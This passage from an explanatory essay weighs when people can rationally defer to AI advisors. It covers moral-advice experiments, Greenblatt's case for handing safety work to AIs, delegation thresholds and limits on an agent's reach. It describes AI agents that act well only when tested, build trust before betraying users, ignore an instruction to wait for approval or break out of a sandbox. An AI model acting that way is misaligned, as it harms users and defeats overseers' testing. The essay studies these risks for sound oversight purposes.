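Lange claims three advantages for his view. It keeps human experts engaged, which should slow their loss of skill. It supports human oversight on grounds of accuracy, without appealing to accountability or autonomy, because somebody has to notice when one of the four situations arises. And it explains why distrust of an unproven system can be rational, though critics might attribute it to a dislike of new technology. He concedes that few current systems meet his standard, which requires sustained accuracy, continuing reliability checks and some way for users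 to detect trouble. Medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come close. Models have improved a great deal since he wrote, but even more accurate models still need reliability checks to meet his standard.

### When the user cannot see the errors

Each of Lange's four exceptions applies only when someone notices a reason not to defer. The agent in the earlier example picks the plan with the higher commission whenever two plans are close. Ruth has no evidence of bias, no rival verdict and no fact that the agent has overlooked, so under Lange's rule she should defer, as she should under preemption.

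The earlier figures show how much she would need to notice. When she disagrees with an agent that is right 90% of the time, the odds are 6 to 1 against her. To justify overriding it, she needs further evidence that is more than six times as likely to turn up if the agent is wrong as if it is right. A phone call to the insurer would do, but a vague feeling that the plan looks expensive would not. If the agent is right 99% of the time, the odds against her rise to 66 to 1. The better the advisor, then, the less difference it makes to an ordinary user's choices which of the two views she holds. (Decision theorists have a formal condition for following an advisor's estimates, called total trust.)

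There is some evidence that scrutinizing AI advice improves decisions. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who engaged with the reasoning. But scrutiny helps only if the error is detectable. In the experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, wrong AI advice on hard questions made people less accurate and more confident.

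Ruth could ask a second AI system. If it is also right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, a yes-or-no answer on which both agree is right about 99% of the time. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, the figure stays at 90%. Models trained on much the same text probably fall somewhere in between. For a user in Ruth's position, the continuing reliability checks Lange demands are more useful than his advice to stay alert, because professional testers can compare thousands of recommendations and she sees only one.

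### Questions with no answer key

The agent's 90% is meaningful only because someone can eventually check what each plan covered. Many questions can't be checked this way. If Dina has fallen out with her co-founder Paul and asks an AI system whether it would be wrong to force him out of the company, no later event will settle the question. The same is true of many philosophical and strategic questions. For example, a government that goes to war never finds out what would have happened if it had stayed at peace.

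Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who observes that people can identify experts most easily when they have an independent check on who gets things right, and that morality has no such check. The track-record argument therefore can't be made for moral advice. The total evidence view also faces a problem, because Dina doesn't know how much weight to give the advice. She could test the advisor on what the philosopher Alvin Goldman calls secondary questions, such as what the main arguments are and what experts have made of them. This would reveal whether the advisor is ignorant of the subject, but not whether a well-informed advisor has good judgment.

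Moral experts are hard to find, and many philosophers think people shouldn't defer on moral questions anyway. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) collects the arguments. It seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor said so. Someone who forms moral beliefs this way doesn't develop her own moral understanding, contributes little to her community's moral thinking, and holds views that are not authentically hers. The paper adds that deferring to a language model is especially inappropriate, because it produces likely text without any concern for truth. This argument is weaker than the others, since people rightly believe thermometers, which have no concern for truth either. The problem is instead that nobody can calibrate a moral advisor as they would a thermometer.

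Paulina Sliwa, whom Lackey also quotes, defends moral advice. A person who fears she is biased can't fix this by thinking harder, since more reflection gives the bias more chances to affect her judgment. Advice is useful because it lets her stop deliberating. Lackey gives the example of someone who is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is excellent at it. That person would surely do worse by combining the colleague's judgment with her own unreliable impressions than by accepting it.

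Sliwa successfully rebuts the claim that moral deference is always a mistake. Dina stands to gain from Paul's departure, so she is a poor judge of whether it would be fair. But this defence works only if the advisor is less biased than the person asking, and sycophantic models tend to take the user's side. Such a model would give Dina the rationalisation that advice is supposed to prevent. The example of the colleague also assumes that we can tell who is excellent at recognising sexism, which McGrath doubts.

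Landes and colleagues recommend instead that people consider the reasons a moral advisor offers and change their minds only if they find those reasons good. For example, a friend might talk someone out of buying an expensive mountain bike by reminding him that he only needs it for five flat miles to work. He can see the point for himself, even if he doesn't trust the friend's taste in bikes. The advisor's competence and loyalty then matter less, but they still matter, because an advisor can mislead even a careful listener by mentioning only the considerations on one side, even if they are all true.

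### How people respond to moral advice from AI

Landes and Everett, of the University of Kent, and Francis, of Oxford, also tested how people respond to advice. In their first experiment, 189 people in the UK read six everyday dilemmas. In one, somebody has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote advice favoring either the selfish or the generous choice, and the researchers attributed it to either ChatGPT or a philosopher called Frederick Shields. On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. The supposed author made no detectable difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

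In the second experiment, 490 people each asked a system called AdviceAI two questions of their own. The researchers had instructed it to be very useful to some participants and useless to others. The useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant to one person who asked about lazy teammates. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless version at −33 and the useful one at 38. Both groups then read the same prewritten advice about a dilemma. The researchers found no evidence that the advisor's bad record made this advice less persuasive.

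In the third experiment, 663 people received a recommendation to take the selfish option. It came with sensible reasons, only a neutral restatement of the dilemma, or absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might resent a low price. The sensible reasons persuaded people no more than the restatement did. A recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points in the selfish direction, and one with absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way, which the researchers had not predicted. They conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, follow it.

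That is probably right, but the third result has another possible explanation. The obvious reason to break the promise is the extra $100, which the restatement also mentioned, so the sensible reasons may have added little that mattered to people. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar result and attributes the advice's influence to the dilemma itself, not to the chatbot's ability to argue. Neither explanation is reassuring for Dina, because a check that catches claims about sentient laptops won't catch a fluent argument for the wrong side, and if an advisor's record has little effect on how far people follow it, the evidence premise plays little part in their moral decisions.

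### Deferring to AI on AI safety

The most extreme proposal for deference is to let AI systems do virtually all the work of building safe successors, managing outside threats and making strategic decisions. Ryan Greenblatt considers it in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). He thinks it would be hugely risky if people had to do it in a hurry, and he would much prefer to have more time, but he expects that people who have run out of time may have no better option.

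Greenblatt sets demanding conditions for handing over to AI systems. They must not be scheming, that is, secretly working against the people who rely on them, though his essay mostly treats this as a separate problem and assumes it is solved. They must accept correction and shutdown. They must pursue human interests faithfully on enormous, open-ended tasks whose results nobody can check, and keep doing so through the equivalent of decades of human work. Their judgment should match that of the best human safety researchers, even on questions where feedback is poor or absent. He would also hand over only to systems slightly more capable than the job requires, because he expects more capable ones to be harder to oversee and more likely to scheme.

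The systems would not have to be perfect at the start. Greenblatt hopes for what he calls a "Basin of Good Deference", in which systems that are good enough make their successors better aligned and wiser than themselves. To take an invented example, if every generation had a 10% chance of producing a badly flawed successor, the chance of ten generations passing without one would be only 35%. If the risk started at 10% but halved with each generation, the chance would be about 81%, and it would barely fall however long the chain became. Given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside threats, Greenblatt tentatively puts the chance of success above 90%. He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but he doesn't know how hard it is to reach.

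One objection is that people who can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones can't validate a judge of those arguments either. If the graders prefer reassuring arguments, training will reward a system for reassuring them, which is the same mechanism that produces sycophancy. Experts on AI safety disagree sharply about fundamental questions, so at least some of them must be judging badly, and there is no agreed way to tell which.

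Greenblatt mostly rejects the argument from disagreement. He names four researchers with very different views and says that judgment as good as any of theirs would probably be good enough. He thinks poor choices might waste a lot of effort, but that experiments would settle many disputes and that any plan relying on human researchers would face the same disagreements. This fairly answers people who say the systems must be wiser than every expert, but it doesn't explain how anyone would verify that a system is as wise as one of them.

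Greenblatt relies on behavioural tests for this. Researchers could measure a system's forecasts, its calibration and its response to new evidence on questions that have answers, and then hope that good judgment carries over to questions that don't. People can validate some judges this way without following their arguments, much as someone who can't play chess can still see who wins. The objection therefore goes too far if it means that no evidence is possible. But no test can confirm that good judgment carries over to the questions that matter most, and Greenblatt does not expect the tests to provide high assurance. He would defer to AI systems once his best guess was that doing so was better than the alternatives, and he acknowledges that the risk might still be extreme at that point. Under that rule, people could defer with little evidence of a system's competence and loyalty because the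 alternatives looked worse.

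## When delegating a decision is rational

A small calculation shows what Greenblatt's rule, to defer once one's best guess favours it, demands in an everyday case. Suppose a right choice is worth 1 to Ruth and a wrong one −1. On her own she chooses rightly 60% of the time, so her expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A loyal agent chooses rightly 90% of the time, which is worth 0.8 to her, and a hostile agent always chooses wrongly, which is worth −1. If p is the probability that her agent is loyal, delegating beats choosing for herself when

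0.8p − (1 − p) > 0.2

This holds when p is above two thirds. Ruth started out 80% confident that her agent was loyal, so she should delegate. (The calculation takes p as given, although estimating it is the hard part.)

But a hostile agent might do worse than buy the wrong plan. It has Ruth's card number and pharmacy records, and could perhaps use them to cause her a loss of 10. The threshold then rises to about 94%. Ruth's 80% is now too low, but the 97% she reached after the agent passed a good test would still be enough.

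Most disloyalty is milder than this. Suppose a disloyal agent steers her towards plans that pay a commission but still delivers 0.5. She would prefer a loyal agent, but delegating is rational at any value of p, because even if the agent is certain to be disloyal, she gets more than the 0.2 she would get alone.

In general, the threshold is (u − d) / (l − d), where u is what the user gets by deciding for herself, l is what a loyal advisor gets her, and d is what a disloyal one gets her, with d below u. People with good judgment need more confidence in the advisor's loyalty. If Ruth were right 80% of the time, her threshold would rise from two thirds to 89%. Making the advisor more competent barely lowers the threshold when the possible loss is large. With a possible loss of 10, a loyal agent that never made a mistake would lower it only from 94% to 93%.

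### Accuracy, alignment and reach

Herrmann and colleagues generalize this kind of calculation into a theory with three parts. *Accuracy* is how good the agent's beliefs are. *Value alignment* is how closely its objectives match the user's. *Reach* is the range of actions open to it, and therefore the range of decisions it will meet. In Ruth's case, the 90% describes accuracy, p describes her uncertainty about alignment, and the fall from −1 to −10 comes from reach. Older economic models of delegation assumed that the person delegating knows the agent's bias. Herrmann and colleagues think this is unrealistic for AI systems, so their theory allows that person to be uncertain about the bias.

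In one of their examples, Bob has more accurate information than Alice, but his interests are not aligned with hers closely enough for her to delegate to him. Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. Without Bob, she would open it, for an expected payoff of 2. Bob has learned one of the values that is *not* in the box. If he used this purely for Alice's benefit, her expected payoff would be 2.33. But opening the box brings him either 4 more than it brings Alice or 3 less, with equal probability. He therefore sometimes opens the box when he should leave it shut for her sake, and sometimes leaves it shut when he should open it, which lowers her expected payoff to 1.92. His information adds about 0.33 to her expected payoff and his bias removes about 0.42, so she should open the box herself.

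### Total trust

Suppose first that the agent's values match the user's exactly, so that only its beliefs are in question. When should she let it make every decision for her? *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) treats deferring to an expert as preferring to give the expert "power of attorney", whatever the decision. It then examines what a person must think of the expert's opinions for this preference to make sense.

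The principle that she should copy the expert's probabilities whenever she learns them, which philosophers call Reflection, fails for experts who are unsure of their own expertise. If Bob is only 80% sure that he is the best judge in the room, nobody can suppose that he is the best judge and also copy his 80%, because on that supposition the probability is 100%.

Dorst and colleagues replace Reflection with a condition they call *total trust*. On learning that the advisor expects a quantity to be at least some value, the user expects at least that value too. In symbols, for every quantity X and every threshold t:

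E_user[X | E_advisor(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

X could be next year's drug bill or the payoff from buying a certain plan. They prove that a user totally trusts the advisor if and only if, for every decision, she expects to do at least as well by letting it decide as by choosing for herself.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a two-state example. In Ruth's case, her insurer either keeps covering her drug next year (state a) or drops it (state b), and she thinks these equally likely. The agent is better informed, assigning a probability of 80% to a when a is the true state and 90% to b when b is. Renewing her plan is worth 1 in state a and −1 in state b, and switching is worth the reverse.

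Ruth expects 0 from either choice. In state a, the agent expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from renewing and −0.6 from switching, so it renews. In state b, it expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from switching and −0.8 from renewing, so it switches. It makes the right choice in both states, so delegating is worth 1 to Ruth, even though the agent is never certain which choice is right.

Ruth also satisfies total trust. If she learned that the agent gave at least 80% to the drug staying covered, she could work out that she was in state a and become certain that the drug would stay covered. Copying the agent's 80% would discard that information. Total trust requires only that her own probability then be at least 80%, so her certainty satisfies it.

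If the agent instead always gives 80% to the state that is *not* the actual one, it will renew when it should switch and switch when it should renew. Delegating is then worth −1, so Ruth should keep the decision. Under a popular revision of Reflection, one adopts the opinions the expert would have after learning that it was the expert. This revision permits Ruth to treat even this agent as an expert. Dorst and colleagues use such a case to show that the revision is too weak.

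A user can trust an agent on every yes-or-no question and still expect to lose by letting it decide. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, a bet pays 29, −3 or −13 in three possible states, to which the user gives probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. She expects to lose 0.26, so she would decline. The agent expects a gain whichever state is actual, so it would always accept. She trusts it on every yes-or-no question about the states, in the sense that learning of its confidence makes her at least as confident. But she does not totally trust it, because its estimates of amounts can still mislead her. This matters for questions like Ruth's, where the size of a bill is as important as whether it arrives.

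Total trust can also be described in terms of accuracy. Dorst and colleagues show that a user totally trusts an advisor exactly when she expects its estimates to be at least as accurate as her own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Total trust is therefore a strict version of the competence premise, and almost nobody meets it on every question. Ruth may know that she will move to another state in June, while the agent does not. She then expects to do better than the agent on any decision that depends on the move, and one such decision is enough to rule out total trust.

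### Trusting an advisor on one subject

People normally trust an advisor on some subjects and not on others. *Local Trust*, a blog post based on the same work, describes a weather forecaster named Alice who gives one of four forecasts:

| Alice's forecast of rain | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 time in 15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1 time in 3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2 times in 5 | 25% |
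| 0% | 1 time in 5 | 0% |

Alice is slightly overconfident when she says 75%. Someone who knows this should still let her decide any bet on rain, whatever its terms, rather than rely on the overall 40% chance of rain. For example, a bet that wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't is worth accepting only if the chance of rain is above 72%. Without a forecast, one would decline it and get nothing. Alice accepts it whenever she forecasts 75% or 100%. Accepting at 75% loses $2 on average, but the sure wins at 100% more than make up for this, so delegating to her gains $1.20 on average.

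Hearing her forecast and then deciding is worth more, about $1.87, because one can correct the 75% to 70% and decline the bet. In general, a user who reasons well and can see the advice without spending money, time or effort never expects to do worse by hearing it and then deciding than by delegating, since she can always follow it. Delegating is better only if it has some other advantage, such as saving her an evening or letting the agent act faster than she could. Alice's case therefore favours the total evidence view over preemption.

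### Every decision or one kind of decision

Herrmann and colleagues next drop the assumption that the agent shares the user's values. They prove that she should then hand over every decision only if she expects to agree with practically all of the agent's preferences. If she learned exactly what the agent believed and valued, and then preferred one action to another, the agent would have to prefer that action too. The proof assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values and that the range of possible actions is rich enough.

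The requirement is so strict because "every decision" includes those where a small difference in values determines the choice. Suppose the agent adds the broker's commission, dollar for dollar, to Ruth's benefit and picks the plan with the highest total, and that commissions never differ by more than $50. In one possible decision, Ruth already knows that plan A is $30 better for her, but plan B pays the broker $50 more. The agent would pick plan B, so Ruth should keep that decision and therefore shouldn't delegate every decision.

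She can still sensibly let the agent choose her health plan. An agent with these values will never pick a plan that it expects to be more than $50 worse for her than the best one, because no commission could make up the difference. If its knowledge of the market saves her $400 a year on average, that outweighs the expected loss from its interest in the commission.

Herrmann and colleagues make a similar point with a bet on rain. The user thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent will say either 60% or 40%, and she considers it so underconfident that she would be certain of rain if it said 60% and certain of no rain if it said 40%. For any bet on rain, she does at least as well by delegating as by deciding on her own. But if the bet cost $0.90 to win $1 and the agent thought rain 60% likely, the agent would decline it, even though she would want to take it if she knew the agent's opinion. Delegating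 this one kind of decision therefore doesn't require agreement about every bet. However, the user and the agent disagree only about beliefs in this example, so the commission case is better evidence that limited delegation can be rational when values differ.

### When the agent faces different decisions

An agent with greater reach than the user can change which options are available, as well as choose better or worse among the ones she already has. It may find offers she would never have seen, or enter an automated negotiation she would never have started. She usually has to decide whether to delegate before any of this happens, so she must compare the decisions she would face with the ones the agent would face.

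Herrmann and colleagues score the user and the agent on a simple kind of decision, whether to accept or reject a gamble. The *loss* is the expected size of their mistakes, which include both accepting gambles that turn out badly and rejecting ones that would have turned out well. The *gain* is the expected winnings from accepting good gambles. The score is the loss minus the gain, and the user should delegate if the agent's score on the gambles it would face is no higher than her own score on the gambles she would face.

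In one illustration, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can reach three boxes and Bob can reach five. Each will encounter one of the boxes they can reach, with every box equally likely, and each value within a box is equally likely.

| Box | Possible values | Average | Opened? | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Yes | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Yes | Both |
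| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | No | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Yes | Bob only |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Yes | Bob only |

Alice's score is −0.11 and Bob's is −1.57, so she should delegate. Comparing expected payoffs leads to the same choice, since Alice can expect about 0.67 if she chooses herself and about 1.9 if Bob chooses for her. She would still do better by delegating if Bob charged her a fee of 1, even though the fee would put his interests at odds with hers. If Bob's worst option were better for her than her own best option, she should delegate even if he were trying to harm her. But if his extra boxes contained large losses that he could inflict on her, she would need to trust him much more than if he had only the same three boxes as her.

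The score and the expected payoff can favor different choices, though, because the score counts a missed gain as a loss. Suppose Ruth would face a sure gain of 1. The agent would face a sure gain of 3 half the time, and otherwise an even chance of winning 9 or losing 10, which it would decline. Delegating is worth 1.5 to her and deciding for herself is worth 1. But the agent's score is 0.75 and hers is −1, and lower is better, so by the scoring rule she should refuse. The agent is penalized for missing the 9, even though it was right to decline. Someone who cares about expected payoffs should compare them directly when the agent would face different gambles from her own. When both would face the same gambles, the problem disappears, because Herrmann and colleagues then compare only the losses, and whoever has the smaller loss always has the higher expected payoff.

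### Controlling what the advisor can influence

If a hostile agent is so dangerous because of how much it can affect, one remedy is to restrict what it can do. But restrictions also limit how useful an agent can be. Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom?* that an agent needs freedom of action to use its better knowledge and judgment, and that the same freedom causes problems when its goals are wrong.

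In 2025 two economists worked out this trade-off for a hospital that asks an AI system which patients need a certain treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The AI is either wholly helpful or wholly hostile. The hospital can't tell which, but it can choose what the AI learns about the patients.

The hospital knows that 40% of patients need the treatment. It can give the AI an attribute, such as a pattern in heart recordings, that splits the patients into 40% who have it and 60% who don't. The hospital doesn't know how the pattern relates to the need for treatment, so it relies on the AI for that information. Suppose that everyone with the pattern needs treatment and nobody else does. A loyal AI reports this, the hospital treats only the patients with the pattern, and the result is 0.4 per patient,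 the best possible.

A hostile AI can report that nobody with the pattern needs treatment and that two thirds of the others do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, which exactly matches what the hospital knows, so checking the report against the hospital's own data would not expose the lie. The hospital then treats the 60% without the pattern, none of whom need it, and the result is −0.6.

The hospital can protect itself by choosing an attribute that picks out a smaller group, just under 20% of patients. The hospital treats a group only if at least half of it seems to need treatment. To get the other group treated, just over 80% of patients, the AI would have to claim that at least half of them needed it. That is more than 40% of all patients, which the hospital knows is false. The AI can therefore affect only the small group, and the result lies between about −0.2 and 0.2.

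| What the AI receives | Result if loyal | Result if hostile | Best policy when the probability of loyalty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40/60 attribute | 0.4 | −0.6 | above two thirds |
| An attribute marking just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between one half and two thirds |
| No attribute | 0 | 0 | below one half |

Halving the benefit cuts the possible harm by two thirds, which is worthwhile for a hospital with moderate confidence in the AI. This advantage disappears if fewer than a third of patients need treatment. If 30% need it, for example, a hostile AI given an attribute that marks 30% of patients can't get the other 70% treated, so there is no outsized harm to remove. Shrinking the marked group then reduces the best and worst results equally, so a hospital that goes by expected value should give the AI full scope if it is more likely loyal than not, and no scope otherwise. A smaller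 group still suits a hospital that wants a guarantee, such as never mistreating more than 10% of its patients.

Ruth could similarly shortlist plans that cover her drug and her doctor, and let the agent choose only from those. Suppose this reduces the worst loss from 10 to 1. It also reduces the value of a loyal agent from 0.8 to 0.6, because the best plan may not be on the list. The threshold then falls from 94% to 75%, so her 80% confidence is enough again.

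The shortlist works only if the agent can't ignore it, and the Meta researcher's agent did ignore her instruction to wait for approval. A prepaid card with $600 on it is a much better limit than an instruction to spend no more than $600, and the shortlist would do little to protect Ruth if the agent kept her main card number and her pharmacy records. Highly capable agents may get past technical limits too, as OpenAI's models did when they broke out of their sandboxed test, so the worst case should include what the agent could do without permission.

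### Limits for a user who doesn't know the odds

Capping the agent's discretion isn't always an improvement. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who must set limits on a biased agent without any idea of how likely various circumstances are. Suppose Ruth's ideal premium is between $300 and $700 a month, depending on facts only the agent can see, and the agent always wants her to pay $200 more than is best. She judges each set of limits by its worst possible outcome, measuring the harm by the square of the error.

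If she lets the agent choose any plan between $300 and $700, she may overpay by $200. If she insists on a $500 plan, she may again be $200 away from her ideal. He and colleagues prove that no fixed limits improve on this worst case, because any limits that let the agent respond to what it knows also expose her to its full bias in some situation. By this standard, she should give the agent full freedom if its bias is below $200 and fix the premium herself if it is larger.

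Ruth can do better by leaving part of the rule to chance. Suppose she allows only a $400 plan with probability one third, and otherwise lets the agent choose between $500 and $700. The rigid rule does well when her needs are low and the flexible one when they are high, so mixing them reduces the worst typical error (the root mean square) from $200 to about $173. The best possible rule reduces it to about $163. That rule always offers a default plan of about $463 and never offers anything between that and about $537. This gap stops the agent from choosing a plan slightly above the default when Ruth needs the least cover. Above the gap, the rule offers a range of plans whose lower and upper limits are partly random.

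Few people will choose their health insurance at random, but rules that allow either a default or a much larger change, with nothing in between, are familiar. He et al. mention a dean who lets a department make a standard salary offer and approves a substantially higher range only for an exceptional candidate. Ruth could similarly tell her agent to renew her old plan unless it finds strong reason for a big change.

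The result depends heavily on her not knowing how likely each circumstance is. If she knew this roughly, the best rule under standard conditions would be a plain range with a cap, as economists have shown in work going back to Bengt Holmström in 1980. Ruth probably knows enough about her own health for a plain cap to make sense, but a company that sends an AI agent into a new market may not know enough about that market.

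### What survives weaker assumptions

Most of these results assume that the agent is consistent, with stable probabilities and values that it always acts on. Herrmann and colleagues admit that real AI systems may not be. A language model might prefer plan A to B, B to C, and C to A, or choose differently when someone rewords the request. The $50 limit on the harm from commissions would then no longer hold, because it depends on the agent always maximising the same total. An agent might also give excellent estimates but fail to act on them. Total trust in its estimates would then be no reason to let it decide.

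Their case against delegating every decision still holds, and Herrmann and colleagues argue that opaque and inconsistent systems strengthen it. This seems right, because if the agent's preferences are circular and Ruth's aren't, she must think at least one of its choices is wrong, unless she is indifferent between all three plans. The threshold calculation also still holds, because it depends only on the average results of delegating, not on why the agent chooses as it does. But the averages have to come from the kind of decision she is about to delegate, since an agent whose behaviour changes with the context may do well on one kind and badly on another.

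The assumption that payoffs are known matters more. Ruth can't really say whether the worst loss is 10 or 100, and the threshold depends on it:

| Worst loss | Loyalty threshold | Tolerable probability of hostility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.94% | 0.06% |

When the possible loss is already large, making it ten times larger cuts the tolerable probability of hostility to about a tenth. Nobody can estimate an AI system's loyalty to within a twentieth of a percentage point, so the calculation gives no usable answer for agents with very great reach. For those agents, a firm limit on the loss is more useful than a better estimate of loyalty. The hospital's protection is weaker than a firm limit because it relies on knowing that 40% of patients need treatment. If a hostile AI could convince the hospital that 50% do, it could get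 the hospital to treat the larger group.

A user can learn some of the missing payoffs from experience. Herrmann and colleagues suggest treating repeated delegation as a learning problem, in which the user sometimes delegates, sometimes decides for herself, and gradually favours whichever does better. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning method converged on the better strategy. They add that trial and error is less suitable when the stakes are high. It would also be slow for Ruth, who buys one policy a year.

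The payoffs considered so far have also been only Ruth's. Korinek and Balwit distinguish *direct alignment*, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from *social alignment*, in which it also considers everyone else it affects. An agent could be well worth delegating to by Ruth's calculation even if it harms other people, because the calculation leaves out those harms.

The least realistic assumption is that an advisor is either wholly helpful or wholly hostile. An agent motivated by commission is neither, and nor is one that has misunderstood what Ruth wants, which Korinek and Balwit count as a common source of misalignment. The hospital model doesn't cover partly aligned systems, and its argument that the hospital only needs to split patients into two groups fails once such a system is possible. He and colleagues do cover one kind of partial misalignment, and their rule remains the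 best even if the user knows only an upper limit on the agent's bias.

Allowing for partial disloyalty can change whether delegating is rational. Suppose Ruth thinks there is an 80% chance that her agent is loyal, an 18% chance that it favours plans with high commissions, and a 2% chance that it is hostile and could cause her a loss of 10. Delegating is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.53, well above the 0.2 she would get alone. If she treated every disloyal agent as hostile, delegating would be worth −1.36, and she would refuse. Even if she were sure that the agent was not loyal, delegating would be better than deciding alone as long as the chance of hostility was below about 3%. She therefore needs evidence about how bad her agent could be, not only about whether it is probably loyal.

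## When good behavior is evidence of loyalty

An agent's past behavior is the obvious evidence of how bad it could be. Over the past year, Ruth's agent has answered a hundred questions about her prescriptions and bills, and she has never caught it favoring anyone else. This clean record supports loyalty only to the extent that a loyal agent was more likely than a disloyal one to produce it.

Suppose that a disloyal agent does something visibly against Ruth's interest in 1 interaction out of 100, at random, and that a loyal one never does. A disloyal agent would then get through a hundred interactions cleanly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Ruth started out 80% confident, so she should now be at

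0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.37) ≈ 92%

Five hundred clean interactions would raise her confidence to 99.8%. But the 1 in 100 has to include her chance of noticing the agent's disloyal acts. If she would notice only a tenth of them, she should use a rate of 1 in 1,000, and her hundred clean interactions raise her confidence only to 82%.

If a disloyal agent can tell when somebody is checking, and misbehaves only when nobody is, every checked interaction will show good behavior whether the agent is loyal or not. Ruth's confidence then stays at 80% no matter how many checks are made.

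Companies that test AI systems face the same problem. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code 1% of the time, the company could put that chance below 1 in 20,000 after the assistant passed 1,000 tests. They call this argument naive because it assumes that the assistant misbehaves at the same rate in tests and in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted less in tests than on the road because their software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode.

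### Honest until it matters

An advisor may also have a reason to behave well when nobody is testing it. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) analyzes a person who must decide, from actions alone, whether to trust somebody whose motives are uncertain. A friend tells the truth, but an enemy often does too while the stakes are low, because accurate advice builds a reputation that the enemy can exploit to betray the person when the stakes are high.

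For example, Ruth first lets the agent choose her pharmacy, where a disloyal agent could gain 1 by cheating her, and then her health plan, where it could gain 100. If it cheated her on the pharmacy, she would find out and drop it. If an honest choice of pharmacy is enough to get the second job, every disloyal agent will choose the pharmacy honestly, and Ruth will learn nothing from that choice about whether her agent is loyal.

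Ruth may delegate the health plan anyway, if the worst loss is small enough that 80% confidence suffices. But if a hostile agent could cause a loss of 10, she needs 94%. She can't refuse every time, because disloyal agents would then have no reason to choose the pharmacy honestly, so an honest choice would prove loyalty and she should delegate. If both sides reason this through, the only stable outcome is for disloyal agents to choose the pharmacy honestly about 24% of the time and for Ruth to delegate the health plan after one honest choice in a hundred. An honest choice then raises her confidence to the 94% she needs. At that level, she expects to do equally well by delegating or choosing for herself, so the agent's good record doesn't improve her expected result on the health plan.

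A record of good behavior on small matters is therefore evidence about behavior on other small matters, and perhaps about competence, but not about behavior on large ones. The usual remedy is to raise the stakes gradually. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies this in a case where one party has information and another, whose motives are in doubt, acts on it. This fits an agent acting on what Ruth tells it. The paper shows that when the possible conflict of interest is large, the stakes should start small and grow.

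One example has ten rounds, with stakes that quadruple each round, and starts with a 10% chance that the acting party's motives are good. A party with bad motives behaves perfectly for the first six rounds, which together carry about 0.4% of the total stakes, so six clean rounds leave the chance of good motives at 10%. After that, a party with bad motives misbehaves some of the time, so continued good behavior raises the chance to 50% by the last round, which carries three quarters of the total. Starting small limits early losses, but all of the evidence comes from the later rounds, where the stakes are higher.

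A loyal advisor can also distort its advice to build a reputation. Atakan and colleagues cite a 2001 result by the economist Stephen Morris, in which an unbiased advisor sometimes withholds the truth early on to avoid looking biased. If Ruth's agent expects her to distrust high commissions, it might avoid the plan with the highest commission even when that plan is best for her.

### Bias and carelessness do show

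Most bad advisors are probably not this patient. The agent that picks the higher commission whenever two plans are close does so whether the plans are cheap or expensive, and whether or not anyone is watching. A careless agent misreads drug lists as often in a test as in ordinary use. A long enough record will reveal both problems, and it can also distinguish them. A tester might check 1,000 of an agent's recommendations and find 60 mistakes. If the agent is merely careless, about half of those mistakes should favor the broker. If 50 of them do, carelessness is not a believable explanation, because it would produce a result that lopsided less than once in ten million tries.

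An advisor's record can't rule out that it behaves differently when nobody is checking. An advisor could do this without plotting anything. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researchers wanted to prevent fast replication, so they measured it in test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others. A developer who keeps discarding models that fail a test could accidentally select for models that behave differently when tested.

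People can also deliberately design a product to behave differently after testing. HP's printers accepted other companies' ink during testing, but a firmware update was timed to make them start rejecting it months later, so no amount of testing in the first month would have revealed the change.

### Tests that a system cannot recognize

If disloyal systems pass tests because they know they are being tested, testers could try to hide the tests from them. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) work out in theory what this would achieve. They ran no experiments on actual AI systems.

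In this setup, a system is either loyal or disloyal, and it faces a task with one good action and one bad one. Once deployed, a disloyal system gains R from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. It gets 0 if the tester doesn't deploy it. The tester can't punish the system or restrict its actions, but can run N practice versions of the task and deploy the system only if it takes the good action in all of them.

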